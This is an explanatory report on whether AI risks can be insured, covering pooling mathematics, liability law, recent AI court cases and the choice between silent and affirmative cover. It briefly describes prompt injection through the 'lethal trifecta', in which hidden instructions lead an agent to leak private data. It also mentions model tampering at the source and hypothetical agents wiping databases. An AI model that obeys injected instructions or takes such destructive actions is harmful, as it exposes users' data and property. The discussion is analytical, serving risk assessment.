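# Insurability of AI Risks and the Role of Technical Safety Measures

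## The conditions that make a risk insurable

A risk is insurable to the degree that it meets the conditions under which an insurer can cover it at a price buyers will pay. Insurers have considered whether storms, terrorism and hacking are insurable, and they are now considering artificial intelligence. Businesses use AI systems to answer customers, read medical scans, write software and make payments, and when a system fails, someone bears the loss. An insurer can cover that loss only if it can estimate, at least roughly, how often such failures will happen, how much they will cost and how many policyholders each will affect at once. Engineers influence these quantities by testing and monitoring AI systems and limiting what they may do, so technical safety work affects how insurable AI risks are.

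Air Canada's customer service chatbot misinformed a passenger about the airline's bereavement fares. The passenger requested a refund in the way the chatbot had described, but the airline refused because the request did not comply with its published policy. A tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay. In *Un-Insurable Generative AI Harms*, Selby (2024) places errors of this kind, in which one system gives one user a wrong answer, in the mildest of four classes.

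In the worst class of risk Selby describes, an attacker tampers with a widely used AI model at its source, harming every business that relies on it. He supposes that a fifth of ChatGPT's users, who then numbered about 100 million in total, each suffer an insured loss of $10,000. The total would be $200 billion, close to the overall losses from the 2011 earthquake and tsunami in Japan. This figure is only an illustration because the $10,000 loss is an assumption.

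An insurer covering the chatbot would want to know how many conversations it handles, what fraction go wrong and how much a wrong answer costs. The airline's records and a decent test would provide much of this information. To cover the tampering, the insurer would need the probability of an attack that has never happened on that scale, the number of its customers who depend on the same model, and some assurance that it would remain solvent after such an attack.

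### The parties and the contract

A developer is the firm that builds an AI model or product, and a deployer is the firm that puts it to use, as Air Canada did with its chatbot. A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model on which developers build many other products. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions, such as making a payment or changing a file, with little or no human oversight.

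Liability insurance covers what the policyholder owes to others it has harmed, while first-party insurance covers the policyholder's own losses. If a deployer's agent wipes a customer's database, the customer's claim falls under liability insurance, and the deployer's lost sales during the clean-up fall under first-party insurance. Ge and Zhu (2023) argue for dedicated liability cover in *AI Liability Insurance With an Example in AI-Powered E-diagnosis System* because most cyber policies respond to outside attacks, whereas an AI system can do harm without being attacked.

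Before selling either kind, the insurer assesses the risk, decides whether to accept it, and sets the terms and the price, called the premium. Insurers call this work underwriting. The policy limit is the most the insurer will pay. Insurers also buy insurance of their own, called reinsurance, to pass on part of the risk they have taken on. Cutler and Zeckhauser explain in *Reinsurance for Catastrophes and Cataclysms* that this lets an insurer shed risks that have become too concentrated. Reinsurance matters most where insurers feel least sure of themselves. In 2021, Selby reports, they passed more than 45% of cyber premiums to reinsurers, far more than in other lines of insurance.

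### What a premium pays for, and why pooling works

A premium has to cover three costs:

> premium = expected loss + expenses + cost of capital

The expected loss is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. Expenses include the cost of selling the policy and handling claims. Capital is the money the insurer holds against a bad year, and its owners want a return on it. According to *Insurability in Microinsurance Markets* (Biener and Eling, 2012), the safety margin includes one loading because losses fluctuate by chance and another because the insurer's estimate of the average loss may be wrong.

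An insurer with 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million loss, should expect 100 claims a year, totaling $100 million. If one policyholder's loss doesn't affect the chance of another's, the number of claims has a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or 9.95, so the total has a standard deviation of about $10 million. In roughly two years out of three, the total will be between $90 million and $110 million. A single policyholder without insurance faces an expected loss of $10,000 with a standard deviation of nearly $100,000. Pooling therefore reduces the standard deviation from about ten times the expected loss to about a tenth of it.

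By the law of large numbers, the average loss per policy approaches its expected value as an insurer adds independent policies. The spread of total losses, relative to the expected total, shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of policies, so losses in small pools remain hard to predict. If 100 policies each carry a 1% annual chance of a $1 million claim, the expected annual loss is $1 million, the standard deviation is also about $1 million, and about one year in thirteen brings three or more claims.

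Berliner (1984), in *Some Thoughts on Uncertainty, the Transfer of Knowledge and Insurability*, described an apparent paradox. An insurer's business is to accept uncertainty, yet it usually becomes more stable the more uncertainty it accepts. His explanation is slightly less strict than the textbook one. A new risk helps the insurer whenever it lowers the standard deviation of the whole portfolio relative to net premium income, even if it is neither identical to the existing risks nor independent of them.

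A larger pool lowers the premium. Suppose an insurer with 10,000 policies holds $30 million of capital in case a year's claims are three standard deviations above what it expects, and its investors want a 10% annual return. That return costs $3 million a year, or $300 per policy. With $10,000 for expected claims and $2,500 for expenses, the premium is $12,800, of which claims take 78%. This is close to the average of 78.1% that Selby gives for professional indemnity insurance, which covers professionals' mistakes, in Australia between 2014 and 2022. With only 100 policies, holding capital by the same rule costs about $3,000 per policy, which raises the premium to $15,500.

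### Berliner's nine criteria and the six conditions

Baruch Berliner, who worked at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published his criteria of insurability in a 1982 book, and researchers have since applied them to terrorism, climate, cyber attacks and pandemics. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) condenses them into six conditions for insuring AI risks: losses occur by chance, their probability and size can be assessed, losses are independent of each other, the maximum loss is limited, the premium is acceptable to both insurer and insured, and there are no intentional acts or moral hazard.

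| Berliner's criterion | What it requires | Nearest of the six conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness of loss | Independent, predictable losses | Chance occurrence; independence |
| Maximum possible loss | An amount the insurer can survive | Bounded maximum loss |
| Average loss per event | A moderate amount | Assessable probability and size |
| Loss exposure | A large enough pool | Assessable probability and size |
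| Information asymmetry | Moral hazard and adverse selection within bounds | No intentional act or moral hazard |
| Insurance premium | Covers costs; buyers can afford it | Acceptable price |
| Cover limits | Buyers find them acceptable | Bounded maximum loss |
| Public policy | Cover fits society's values | No intentional act or moral hazard |
| Legal restrictions | The law permits the cover | None |

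Leung and colleagues count eight criteria in Berliner, leaving out legal restrictions, and their shorter list has no separate condition for adverse selection. Berliner's fourth criterion originally required frequent losses. Biener and Eling changed it to a large pool of policyholders, partly because the cost of handling very frequent claims can push the premium above the benefit.

### Why each condition matters

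An insurer that covers a loss certain to happen has to charge the full amount of the loss plus expenses. Some AI failures are close to certain. Leung and colleagues point to agents that can read private data, take in content from strangers and send messages out, a combination that the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or an e-mail, and the agent follows them and sends out the private data. This weakness comes from how the deployer set up the agent, so the loss depends less on chance than a house fire does. Leung and colleagues advise removing one of the three capabilities before considering insurance.

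Assessing probability is harder for AI than for most risks because insurers price from past claims, and in 2024 Selby found no detailed claims history for generative AI. Suppose the insurer of the 10,000 policies, lacking such a history, knows only that the yearly chance of loss is the same for every policy and is equally likely to be 0.5% or 1.5%. The expected bill is still $100 million, but the true average is either $50 million or $150 million. The estimate is therefore off by $50 million, five times the spread that chance alone produces. Selling more policies does not shrink this error as a share of the expected bill, because the same mistake affects the estimate for every policy.

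Pooling depends on losses being independent, and shared software makes them less so. In Ge and Zhu's model of automated diagnosis, the number of patients a faulty system reaches equals the number one doctor would reach, multiplied by the machine's speed advantage and by the number of machines in use. They cite 3.6 minutes per scan for a doctor and 0.74 for the AI, so a thousand machines with the same fault would reach about 4,900 times as many patients as one mistaken doctor. If a thousand hospitals own those machines, their claims arrive together. Such correlated losses and heavy tails (rare, very large events that make up much of the expected loss) set the hardest limits on private cover.

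A policy limit caps what the insurer pays under one contract. Leung and colleagues list AI products on sale with limits of $25 million from Armilla and $50 million from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, both specialists in AI cover. Total exposure can still be very large, since 10,000 policies with a $25 million limit could require payouts of up to $250 billion. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a blueprint for AI insurance published in 2026, estimates that the private market could cover losses in the low tens of billions of dollars from a single catastrophe, and only under strain. An insurer can always lower its limits until it is comfortable with the exposure, but a $1 million policy is of little use to a buyer who fears a $100 million claim. Berliner therefore requires that buyers find the limits acceptable.

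The premium must be acceptable to both the insurer and the buyer. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, expresses this as an interval: the premium must be at least the insurer's break-even price, including capital for extreme losses, and at most what a risk-averse buyer will pay. A standard model of such a buyer assumes that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth, so each further dollar lost hurts more than the last. On that assumption, a firm worth $2 million would pay up to about $13,800 to insure against a 1% chance of losing $1 million. It would accept the large pool's price of $12,800 but refuse the small pool's $15,500, although its own risk is the same in both cases. A firm worth $10 million would pay only up to about $10,500, so it does better to carry the risk itself at either price.

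The last condition is that the loss must be accidental from the policyholder's point of view, given what it does and knows. A firm that can choose when a loss occurs could cause one to collect the payout. Leung and colleagues give the example of "AI-washing", in which a company knowingly misleads investors about its use of AI. Liability policies have long excluded deliberate misstatements of any sort. A criminal's attack on the firm meets the condition because the firm did not intend it.

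Moral hazard, the tendency to take less care because someone else bears the loss, is the milder and more common problem. In Ge and Zhu's model, the insurer can see the loss but not the effort an AI company spent on preventing it. The company's wealth at the end of the year is its starting wealth minus the cost of that effort, the premium, and any share of the loss the insurer does not pay. Under full cover that share is zero, so spending on prevention only reduces the company's wealth. Insurers commonly respond with a deductible, the first part of each loss, which the policyholder pays.

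Adverse selection is the tendency of worse risks to buy cover when the insurer cannot tell them from better ones. Suppose half the firms in a pool have a 0.5% chance of a $1 million loss, the other half have a 1.5% chance, and all pay the average expected loss of $10,000, before expenses. That price is twice the safer firms' expected loss. If they leave, the average claim cost among the remaining firms is $15,000, and the insurer must raise its price or lose money. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* describes the same pattern for AI agents, with high-risk users buying high limits while low-risk users stop buying at the pooled price.

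### A matter of degree

*An Investigation into the Insurability of Pandemic Risk* (Schanz, Eling and colleagues, 2020), a study for the insurers' body the Geneva Association, states that a risk is uninsurable if it fails a single criterion. It also states that insurability "is not an exact science", which fits the study's own scoring better, since each criterion is graded from less problematic to highly problematic rather than as pass or fail. A firm may call a risk uninsurable because nobody sells the cover, the cover on sale is too small, or it costs too much. A firm with more money, or an insurer with more capital and a stronger appetite for risk, may judge the same loss differently.

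Schanz and colleagues found that the insurability of pandemic risk depends heavily on the kind of loss. Insurers worldwide collected about $30 billion a year in premiums for business interruption, the income a firm loses while it cannot trade. The estimated $4.5 trillion of output lost in 2020 equals 150 years of those premiums. Schanz and colleagues judged the interruption risk uninsurable, partly because governments had chosen to close whole economies at once. They judged life cover against the same virus insurable because insurers had long mortality records to price from and the losses were far smaller relative to what life insurers could bear.

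Insurability therefore has to be assessed separately for each AI risk. Leung and colleagues score hallucination, the confident invention of false answers, as meeting all six conditions. They score the dependence of many firms on a few foundation models as failing three (independence, a bounded maximum and an acceptable price). Biased output only partially meets three conditions, but they still call it insurable if the policyholder has controls in place. They base these judgements on public material rather than insurance claims, and there is some reason to doubt that hallucination meets the independence condition. It does if each deployer's errors arise separately, but two deployers that rely on the same foundation model may well get the same wrong answer in the same week.

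The boundary between insurable and uninsurable risks also moves. Berliner describes an insurer that sets the highest probability of ruin it will tolerate. When it improves its portfolio or reinsurance, its probability of ruin falls below that level, and it can cover risks it used to refuse. Cyber insurance has been near the boundary for most of its history. In *Insurability of Cyber Risk*, Biener, Eling and Wirfs (2015) assessed 994 cyber losses against Berliner's criteria and found serious problems with interrelated losses, lack of data and information asymmetries. Insurers had nonetheless been selling cyber policies since 1997. Selby recounts that when ransomware claims later increased, some insurers left the market and the others raised premiums, lowered limits and required better security before issuing a policy.

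## Compensable harm: which AI losses the law can charge to someone

Liability insurance covers an AI loss only if a court could order someone to pay for it. A loss is compensable in this sense if it meets four requirements: an identifiable claimant, harm that can be measured in money, a cause the claimant can prove, and a defendant the law holds responsible. A firm may still buy first-party cover for a loss that fails one of these requirements, as it does for hail damage, but it cannot recover the loss from another party in court.

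### Rules of responsibility

Whether a defendant is liable depends on which legal rule applies. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo et al., 2024) identifies four rules of US law as the most relevant to AI insurance. Contract is a fifth basis for liability.

| Rule | What the claimant must show besides loss and cause | Possible AI case |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant did not take reasonable care against a foreseeable injury | A clinic ignores known errors in its scan-reading software |
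| Product liability | The product had a defect in its design, manufacture or accompanying information | A self-driving car fails to brake for cyclists |
| Abnormally dangerous activities | The activity is unusual and very risky even with reasonable care | None settled; blasting is the classic example |
| Vicarious liability | An employee did wrong within the scope of the job | Perhaps an AI agent acting for its user |
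| Contract | The defendant broke a promise to the claimant | A vendor's agent misses a guaranteed error rate |

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it caused even if it took every reasonable precaution. This rule applies fully to abnormally dangerous activities, but product liability still requires a defect. In many US states, the claimant proves a design defect by showing that the maker could reasonably have adopted a safer design, which is close to proving that the maker was careless.

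Negligence leaves open how much care is reasonable. Judge Learned Hand offered a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbor with nobody aboard. A defendant who omitted a precaution was negligent if

> B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L its size. If the precaution makes the harm less likely without ruling it out, P is the reduction in probability.

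Suppose a software firm's agent has a 2% chance per year of wiping a customer's database, which would cost the customer $1 million. A confirmation step before every deletion costs $8,000 a year and cuts the chance to 0.5%. It prevents $15,000 of expected loss a year, so a firm that leaves it out is negligent. Paying an engineer to approve each command would cost $60,000 a year and cut the chance further, to 0.1%, but this would prevent only another $4,000 of expected loss, so the firm can reasonably do without the engineer.

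If the firm has installed the confirmation step and the agent wipes the database anyway, the customer bears the $1 million loss under negligence and the firm bears it under strict liability. Strict liability therefore moves an expected $5,000 a year from the customer to the firm, and a liability insurer would have to add that amount to the premium. Judges and juries rarely do this arithmetic explicitly. In AI cases they would often lack a reliable estimate of P, and they may look instead at whether the firm followed a recognized technical standard.

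### How developer and deployer share the bill

Weil and colleagues sort AI failures into three kinds: the system is not capable enough for its task, it pursues goals that conflict with its user's, or a user directs it to do harm. They expect developers and providers to bear most of the liability for the first two kinds, and users to be liable for the third. A deployer may also be liable if it knows a system's limits but still uses it dangerously. For example, after a car collision, US courts usually look first at whether the driver took care, but they will look more at the vehicle's design as software takes over the driving.

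A contract between the developer and the deployer can shift the loss again. Suppose a deployer pays $50,000 a year for a model under a contract that caps the developer's liability at one year's fees. If the agent causes a $2 million loss to a third party and a court orders the deployer to pay, the deployer recovers $50,000 from the developer and bears the remaining $1.95 million. The cap does not bind the third party, who did not sign the contract and may be able to sue the developer directly. A customer who accepted the terms is in a weaker position. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan leaves losses caused by its AI agent with the customer.

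### The requirements in court

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) involved a simple claim over what an airline's chatbot told a passenger. The loss was the difference between two fares, and a screenshot showed what the chatbot had written. Only responsibility was in dispute. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia disagreed and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot, so the passenger did not need to find out who had built the software. The tribunal awarded the passenger 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

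Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, sued Google for defamation in state court on March 11, 2025, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*. The company says that AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above Google's search results, falsely reported that the state's attorney general had sued it. Wolf River put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million, according to *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to the Minnesota court because Google had moved it to federal court too late.

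In Wolf River's case, the claimant and the defendant are clear, and Google can pay, but proving what caused the full loss will be difficult. At least one loss is well documented: a customer canceled a $150,000 contract after reading about the supposed lawsuit on Google. It would take about 165 contracts of that size to reach $24.7 million, and Wolf River may have to show what each customer saw. It is also claiming presumed damages, which defamation law sometimes allows without proof of a specific loss. According to the Volokh Conspiracy, the case is considerably stronger than some earlier ones because Wolf River does not appear to be a public figure and has evidence of real losses.

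A false statement by an AI is not enough on its own to create a compensable loss. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a reporter that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court rejected the suit in May 2025. Bensinger recounts in *Si la IA difama a alguien, ¿quién es el responsable?* that one reason was that the reporter had not trusted the answer and soon found it to be untrue. Nobody had believed the statement, so it was hard to identify any loss to Walters.

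Several other claimants have got further or are still waiting:

- In Munich, a regional court issued a temporary injunction over AI Overviews that linked two publishers to scams. UTS (2026) reports that the court's preliminary ruling made Google directly responsible for the false claims.
- In Illinois, a federal judge let part of James Keene's defamation case against Google proceed in September 2026. Keene says AI Overviews described him as serving a life sentence. He filed an amended complaint on October 14, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026).
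- In Ontario, the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is seeking at least 1.5 million dollars from Google over a summary that called him a convicted sex offender. Search Engine Journal's *Google Sued For AI Overview Misinformation* reports that he lost a concert booking and that he also argues the product had a defective design.

The suits over deaths rest on negligence and product liability. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, filed in Florida in October 2024, a mother sued the maker of the chatbot app Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. She also sued Google as a supplier of the underlying technology. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the claims go ahead, treating the app as a product for claims about its design but not for claims about the ideas expressed in conversations. In January 2026 both companies agreed to settle this case and several similar ones on undisclosed terms.

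In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a 16-year-old brought similar claims in California in August 2025. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November, four of them over suicides. Later that month, OpenAI denied responsibility for the Raines' loss and attributed it to their son's misuse of ChatGPT. Neither the Raines nor Garcia specified an amount of damages in their complaints.

Courts routinely put figures on the losses from a death, including lost earnings, funeral costs and, in many states, lost companionship. Causation is contested because courts have traditionally treated a suicide as an independent act that breaks the link between an earlier wrong and the death, though with exceptions. Chat logs give families unusually detailed evidence of what preceded the suicide. The Character.AI settlement agreements leave the question of causation undecided, so insurers can learn from them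 that such claims cost money, but not how often claimants would win. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* treats the progression from invented refund policies to wrongful-death suits as a sign that the worst AI incidents are becoming more severe.

Authors who object to the use of their books as training data have trouble measuring their loss, because each book is one among millions that the model learns from. US copyright law lets the owner of a registered work claim a statutory sum instead of proving actual damage. The sum is normally $750 to $30,000 per work, and can reach $150,000 if the infringement was willful.

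In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a California judge held in June 2025 that training a model on books was fair use, which requires no license, but that building a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 works, and the court gave the settlement preliminary approval that September. Statutory damages for the same works could have ranged from $360 million to $72 billion. Even an insurer that knew the exact number of books would face this 200-to-1 range. It would also object that the loss was hardly accidental, because Anthropic chose to download the copies.

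Another California judge ruled for Meta that same week in *Kadrey v. Meta*, because the 13 authors suing had not produced adequate evidence that Meta's model harmed the market for their books. He suggested that authors with better evidence could win.

### European law in December 2026

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), settles some of these questions by statute. It applies to products that firms place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Software counts as a product whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. The directive excludes free and open-source software that nobody develops or supplies commercially, but a firm that builds such software into a commercial product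 can be liable for the software's defects.

Germany published its new product liability act on October 27, 2026, as A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports. Spain was still at an early stage in late October, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Older products stay under the 1985 directive, so both regimes will apply for about ten years.

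A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. The European Union's directive also makes these easier to prove. Once the claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes a defect if the defendant fails to comply. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court then presumes it unless the defendant rebuts the presumption. German courts will also be able to order third parties, such as software suppliers, to disclose evidence. The law firm Covington (2025) expects the new rules to increase the number of claims.

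A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defense. An AI developer is unlikely to avoid liability by arguing that its model's behavior was unforeseen because, under the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior remains liable for harm that behavior causes. A manufacturer also cannot avoid liability on the ground that a software defect arose after the sale if it still controlled the software, for example through updates.

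Under these rules, a deployer also counts as a manufacturer if it puts its own brand on someone else's AI system, or if it substantially modifies a system outside the original maker's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. If several firms are liable, the victim can claim the whole sum from any of them, and that firm must then try to recover a share from the others. The firms cannot use a contract to limit what they owe the victim.

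The directive covers a narrow list of losses, however. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. The directive excludes property used solely for work and data with any professional use. If a faulty AI system ruins a freelancer's laptop and the data on it, the freelancer can claim for the family photographs but not for the clients' files, and for the laptop only if it was also for private use. Purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not trigger liability under the directive, so the Air Canada passenger's overpaid fare and Wolf River's canceled contracts would not qualify.

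Chatbots raise a further problem because information is not a product under the directive. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its column had wrongly told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A person harmed by following a chatbot's medical advice will argue that the AI system was defective, and the developer will reply that information alone caused the harm. Courts have not yet settled which argument prevails under the new text.

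In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to strengthen claimants' procedural position in claims based on fault, as Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) explains. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would probably withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement among member states. EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) dates the official notice of withdrawal to October 6, 2025. A job applicant whom a hiring system unfairly rejects must therefore rely on other laws, most of them national.

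Some countries are adding their own rules. In Italy, a decree in force since September 30, 2026 gives people harmed by AI systems access to evidence, a rebuttable presumption of causation and the right to sue the liability insurer directly, according to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*. On October 8, the UK's Law Commission proposed treating software and AI systems as products. UK law has not changed. The consultation runs until January 14, 2027, and a final report is due late that year, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

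### Losses that stay where they fall

Some harms are large in total but too small for any one victim to justify a lawsuit. If false AI-written news cost 50 million people $2 each in wasted time and bad decisions, the total loss would be $100 million. Collective actions help only if the members have a loss the court recognizes. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court considered the claims of 8,185 people whom a credit agency's software had wrongly flagged as possible terrorists. It ruled that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to third parties could recover damages for the false flags. For harms such as declining trust in the news, it is hard to name even one person with a distinct loss.

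Other victims are easy to identify but cannot prove what caused their loss. Suppose doctors miss 4% of tumors and an AI scan reader misses 5%. Among 10,000 patients with tumors, the software misses 500, of whom doctors would have missed about 400. If nobody can tell which 100 the doctors would have caught, each of the 500 patients has a 20% chance of being one of them. Courts generally require claimants to show that the alleged cause is more likely than not, so all 500 could lose their cases even though the switch to software harmed 100 of them. The European presumption would not obviously help, since a claimant must still show that the causal link is likely. Some US courts compensate patients for a lost chance of recovery, which would give each of the 500 a fraction of the full damages.

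Fraud victims often know what caused their loss but can't find the person liable for it. Criminals used deepfake replicas of colleagues on a video call to obtain £20 million from the engineering firm Arup. Arup was the victim, although aicentral's *The coverage gap* lists the case among those in which AI output made the deploying company liable. The thieves owe Arup the money, but unless someone finds them, Arup must rely on its own insurance.

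Pure economic loss is financial loss that does not follow from an injury to the claimant or damage to the claimant's property. US courts generally refuse to award it for negligence. In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), a dry dock damaged a ship's propeller, and the firm that had chartered the ship could not recover the profits it lost during the repair. Suppose a foundation model fails for a day, a payment service that relies on it stops working, and 1,000 shops lose $3,000 of profit each, or $3 million in total. The shops have no contract with the model's developer and no damaged property, so their negligence claims against the developer would generally fail. Courts fear that if they allowed such claims, a single mistake could create liability without any natural limit. That liability would also be very hard to insure.

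The bar on recovering pure economic loss has exceptions. The Air Canada passenger's loss was purely financial, but the law of negligent misrepresentation protects people who reasonably rely on a business's statements to them. Defamation law protects Wolf River's trade, and parties can agree in a contract to compensate lost profits. In Germany, tort law mostly excludes pure economic loss, while French law has no general bar.

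Mass deaths may make the requirements for compensation impossible to meet. At $10 million per life, roughly the value US agencies use when weighing safety rules, an AI-assisted attack that killed 100,000 people would cause $1 trillion of harm. Weil and colleagues point out that terrorists would be liable, but liability is unlikely to deter them because courts could not reach enough of their assets. The developer might also be liable, but it would be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay damages beyond its assets and insurance. In a still larger catastrophe, the relatives who would normally bring the claims might also be dead.

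### The dispute over strict liability

Weil and colleagues favor strict liability for a subset of AI harms, combined with compulsory insurance for certain uses and wider punitive damages for catastrophes too large to insure. Much of the economic case for strict liability goes back to Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Shavell showed that a negligence rule encourages people to take care in a risky activity but does not stop them from doing too much of it.

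The software firm's agent, for example, still causes $5,000 a year of expected harm with the confirmation step in place. Suppose the firm earns only $3,000 a year from running it and nobody else benefits. The firm keeps the agent running under negligence, because someone else bears the harm. It would lose $2,000 a year under strict liability, so it would switch the agent off, which is the better outcome. The argument is strongest when the victims are strangers, because a customer who understands the risk can demand a lower price or a contractual promise, which makes the firm pay for the harm under either rule.

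A second argument for strict liability is that it encourages developers to look for precautions that do not exist yet. To prove negligence, a claimant has to identify something the developer should have done. If nobody knows how to prevent a type of failure in a foundation model, the developer has not been careless and owes nothing, so the threat of lawsuits gives it little reason to look for a remedy. Under strict liability, the developer has to pay for the failure anyway. The claimant also does not have to argue about reasonable care in a field where the developer knows far more than any outside expert.

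The main objection is that strict liability can penalize the safer technology. If human drivers have 100 crashes a year, each causing $100,000 of harm, and a driver is negligent in 40 of them, the negligent drivers owe $4 million. Self-driving cars that cut the number of crashes to 50 would reduce the harm from $10 million to $5 million, but under strict liability their makers would owe the full $5 million, more than the drivers did. Weil and colleagues partly accept this point and suggest easier rules for technologies that are demonstrably safer, such as future autonomous vehicles. Safety is easier to demonstrate for cars, which have long crash records, than for general-purpose agents.

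Strict liability for developers could also make deployers less careful when they decide what an agent may access and which actions need approval, because the developer may have to pay for the deployer's mistakes. Courts can divide the cost between them afterward, but this brings back the argument about reasonable care that strict liability was supposed to avoid. The US rule on abnormally dangerous activities is also hard to apply to AI, because it covers unusual activities and using AI is becoming ordinary. Advocates of strict liability would probably have to limit the rule to something narrower, such as developing models with particular dangerous capabilities, or ask legislatures to act.

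Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability legislation in October 2026. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. Her reply holds better for prevention than for compensation, because the Act regulates companies and provides for fines but gives victims no right to damages. Reviving the withdrawn directive, which was meant to help claimants prove fault, would not introduce strict liability. Stanciuc also reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has floated a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

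Strict liability brings insurers more claims, but they no longer have to estimate the chance that a court will find the policyholder careless. Under negligence, the expected payout depends on that chance as well as on the chance of a failure and the size of the loss. Courts have decided so few AI cases that insurers can do little better than guess how they will rule on carelessness. Under either rule, insurers must estimate how often systems fail, and claimants must prove what caused their losses.

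## Silent cover, affirmative cover and exclusion

When a firm owes damages for an AI failure or loses money of its own, the wording of its policies determines whether an insurer pays. Under silent cover, the policy neither mentions nor excludes AI, so its general terms apply to the loss. Affirmative cover expressly includes AI losses, while an exclusion removes a stated kind of loss from the policy. Firms usually buy separate policies for injuries to the public, professional mistakes, hacking, theft and lawsuits against their directors, so one firm's policies may include all three approaches.

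### One fraud, several policies

Suppose an accounts clerk joins a video call with deepfakes of the finance director and two colleagues, and on their instructions sends $5 million to criminals, much as happened at Arup. According to an article in the National Law Review, such a fraud may look like a crime loss, a cyber incident, a failure of internal controls or a management problem, and no single policy is certain to pay.

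Crime insurance covers theft, but the clerk made the transfer willingly, and a crime policy may cover this kind of deception only up to a sublimit, a lower cap on one type of loss. With a $10 million limit and a $250,000 sublimit, the firm would recover 5% of the $5 million it lost. Leung and colleagues note that it is also unclear whether AI-generated content counts as a "direct" communication under crime policies. The cyber insurer may object that nobody broke into the firm's computers. Directors' and officers' insurance would help if shareholders sued the managers over weak payment controls, but it would not replace the stolen money. General liability insurance would not help either, because no one outside the firm lost anything.

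Even a policy that names deepfakes may not reimburse money that someone was deceived into transferring. In December 2025 the cyber insurer Coalition announced a deepfake endorsement, an amendment to its standard policy. Leung and colleagues describe it as covering the cost of responding to the incident, which leaves the lost money to the crime policy.

### The precedent of silent cyber cover

Broadly worded policies cover new risks by default. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* explains that general liability policies cover "occurrences" and directors' policies cover "wrongful acts", so a new kind of accident or misconduct is covered unless an exclusion removes it. Insurers came to cover cyber losses this way without planning to.

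Insurers learned from NotPetya how much silent cover could cost them. In June 2017 this malicious software spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and disabled their computers. The drug maker Merck claimed about $1.4 billion, mainly under property policies. Its insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for acts of war, because Western governments blamed the attack on Russia. A New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck in 2023, and the parties settled in January 2024, a day before the state's supreme court was due to hear the case.

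Lloyd's of London is a marketplace where groups of investors called syndicates insure unusual risks. In July 2019, while that lawsuit was still running, it directed every syndicate to state whether each policy covered or excluded cyber losses, and it phased the rule in from January 2020. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes this change. CSIS also estimates that specialist cyber insurance took about 20 years to grow from narrow policies with low limits into an ordinary business purchase, and that insurers were adding cyber exclusions to general policies for much of that time.

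Exclusions and new insurance products for AI have arrived almost together. AI losses are also harder to classify than cyber losses. Leung and colleagues observe that the usual question in a silent cyber dispute is whether a cyber event is part of some other loss. AI may be the cause of a loss, the tool someone used to bring it about, the product that failed, or only part of the background.

Nobody has measured how much AI exposure sits in silent cover. A July 2026 report from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which CSIS cites, estimated that silent cover holds more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents. AIUC sells affirmative cover, so it benefits if silent cover seems large and unreliable, although the report's co-authors included researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI. Insurers have little data to check the estimate against. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed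 144 market participants in mid-2025 and concluded that most answers reflected opinion, because insurers rarely ask how their customers use AI. Lockton Re, a reinsurance broker, wrote in February 2026 that general liability insurers do not model or price AI risks.

### Fifty-five threats and 26 products

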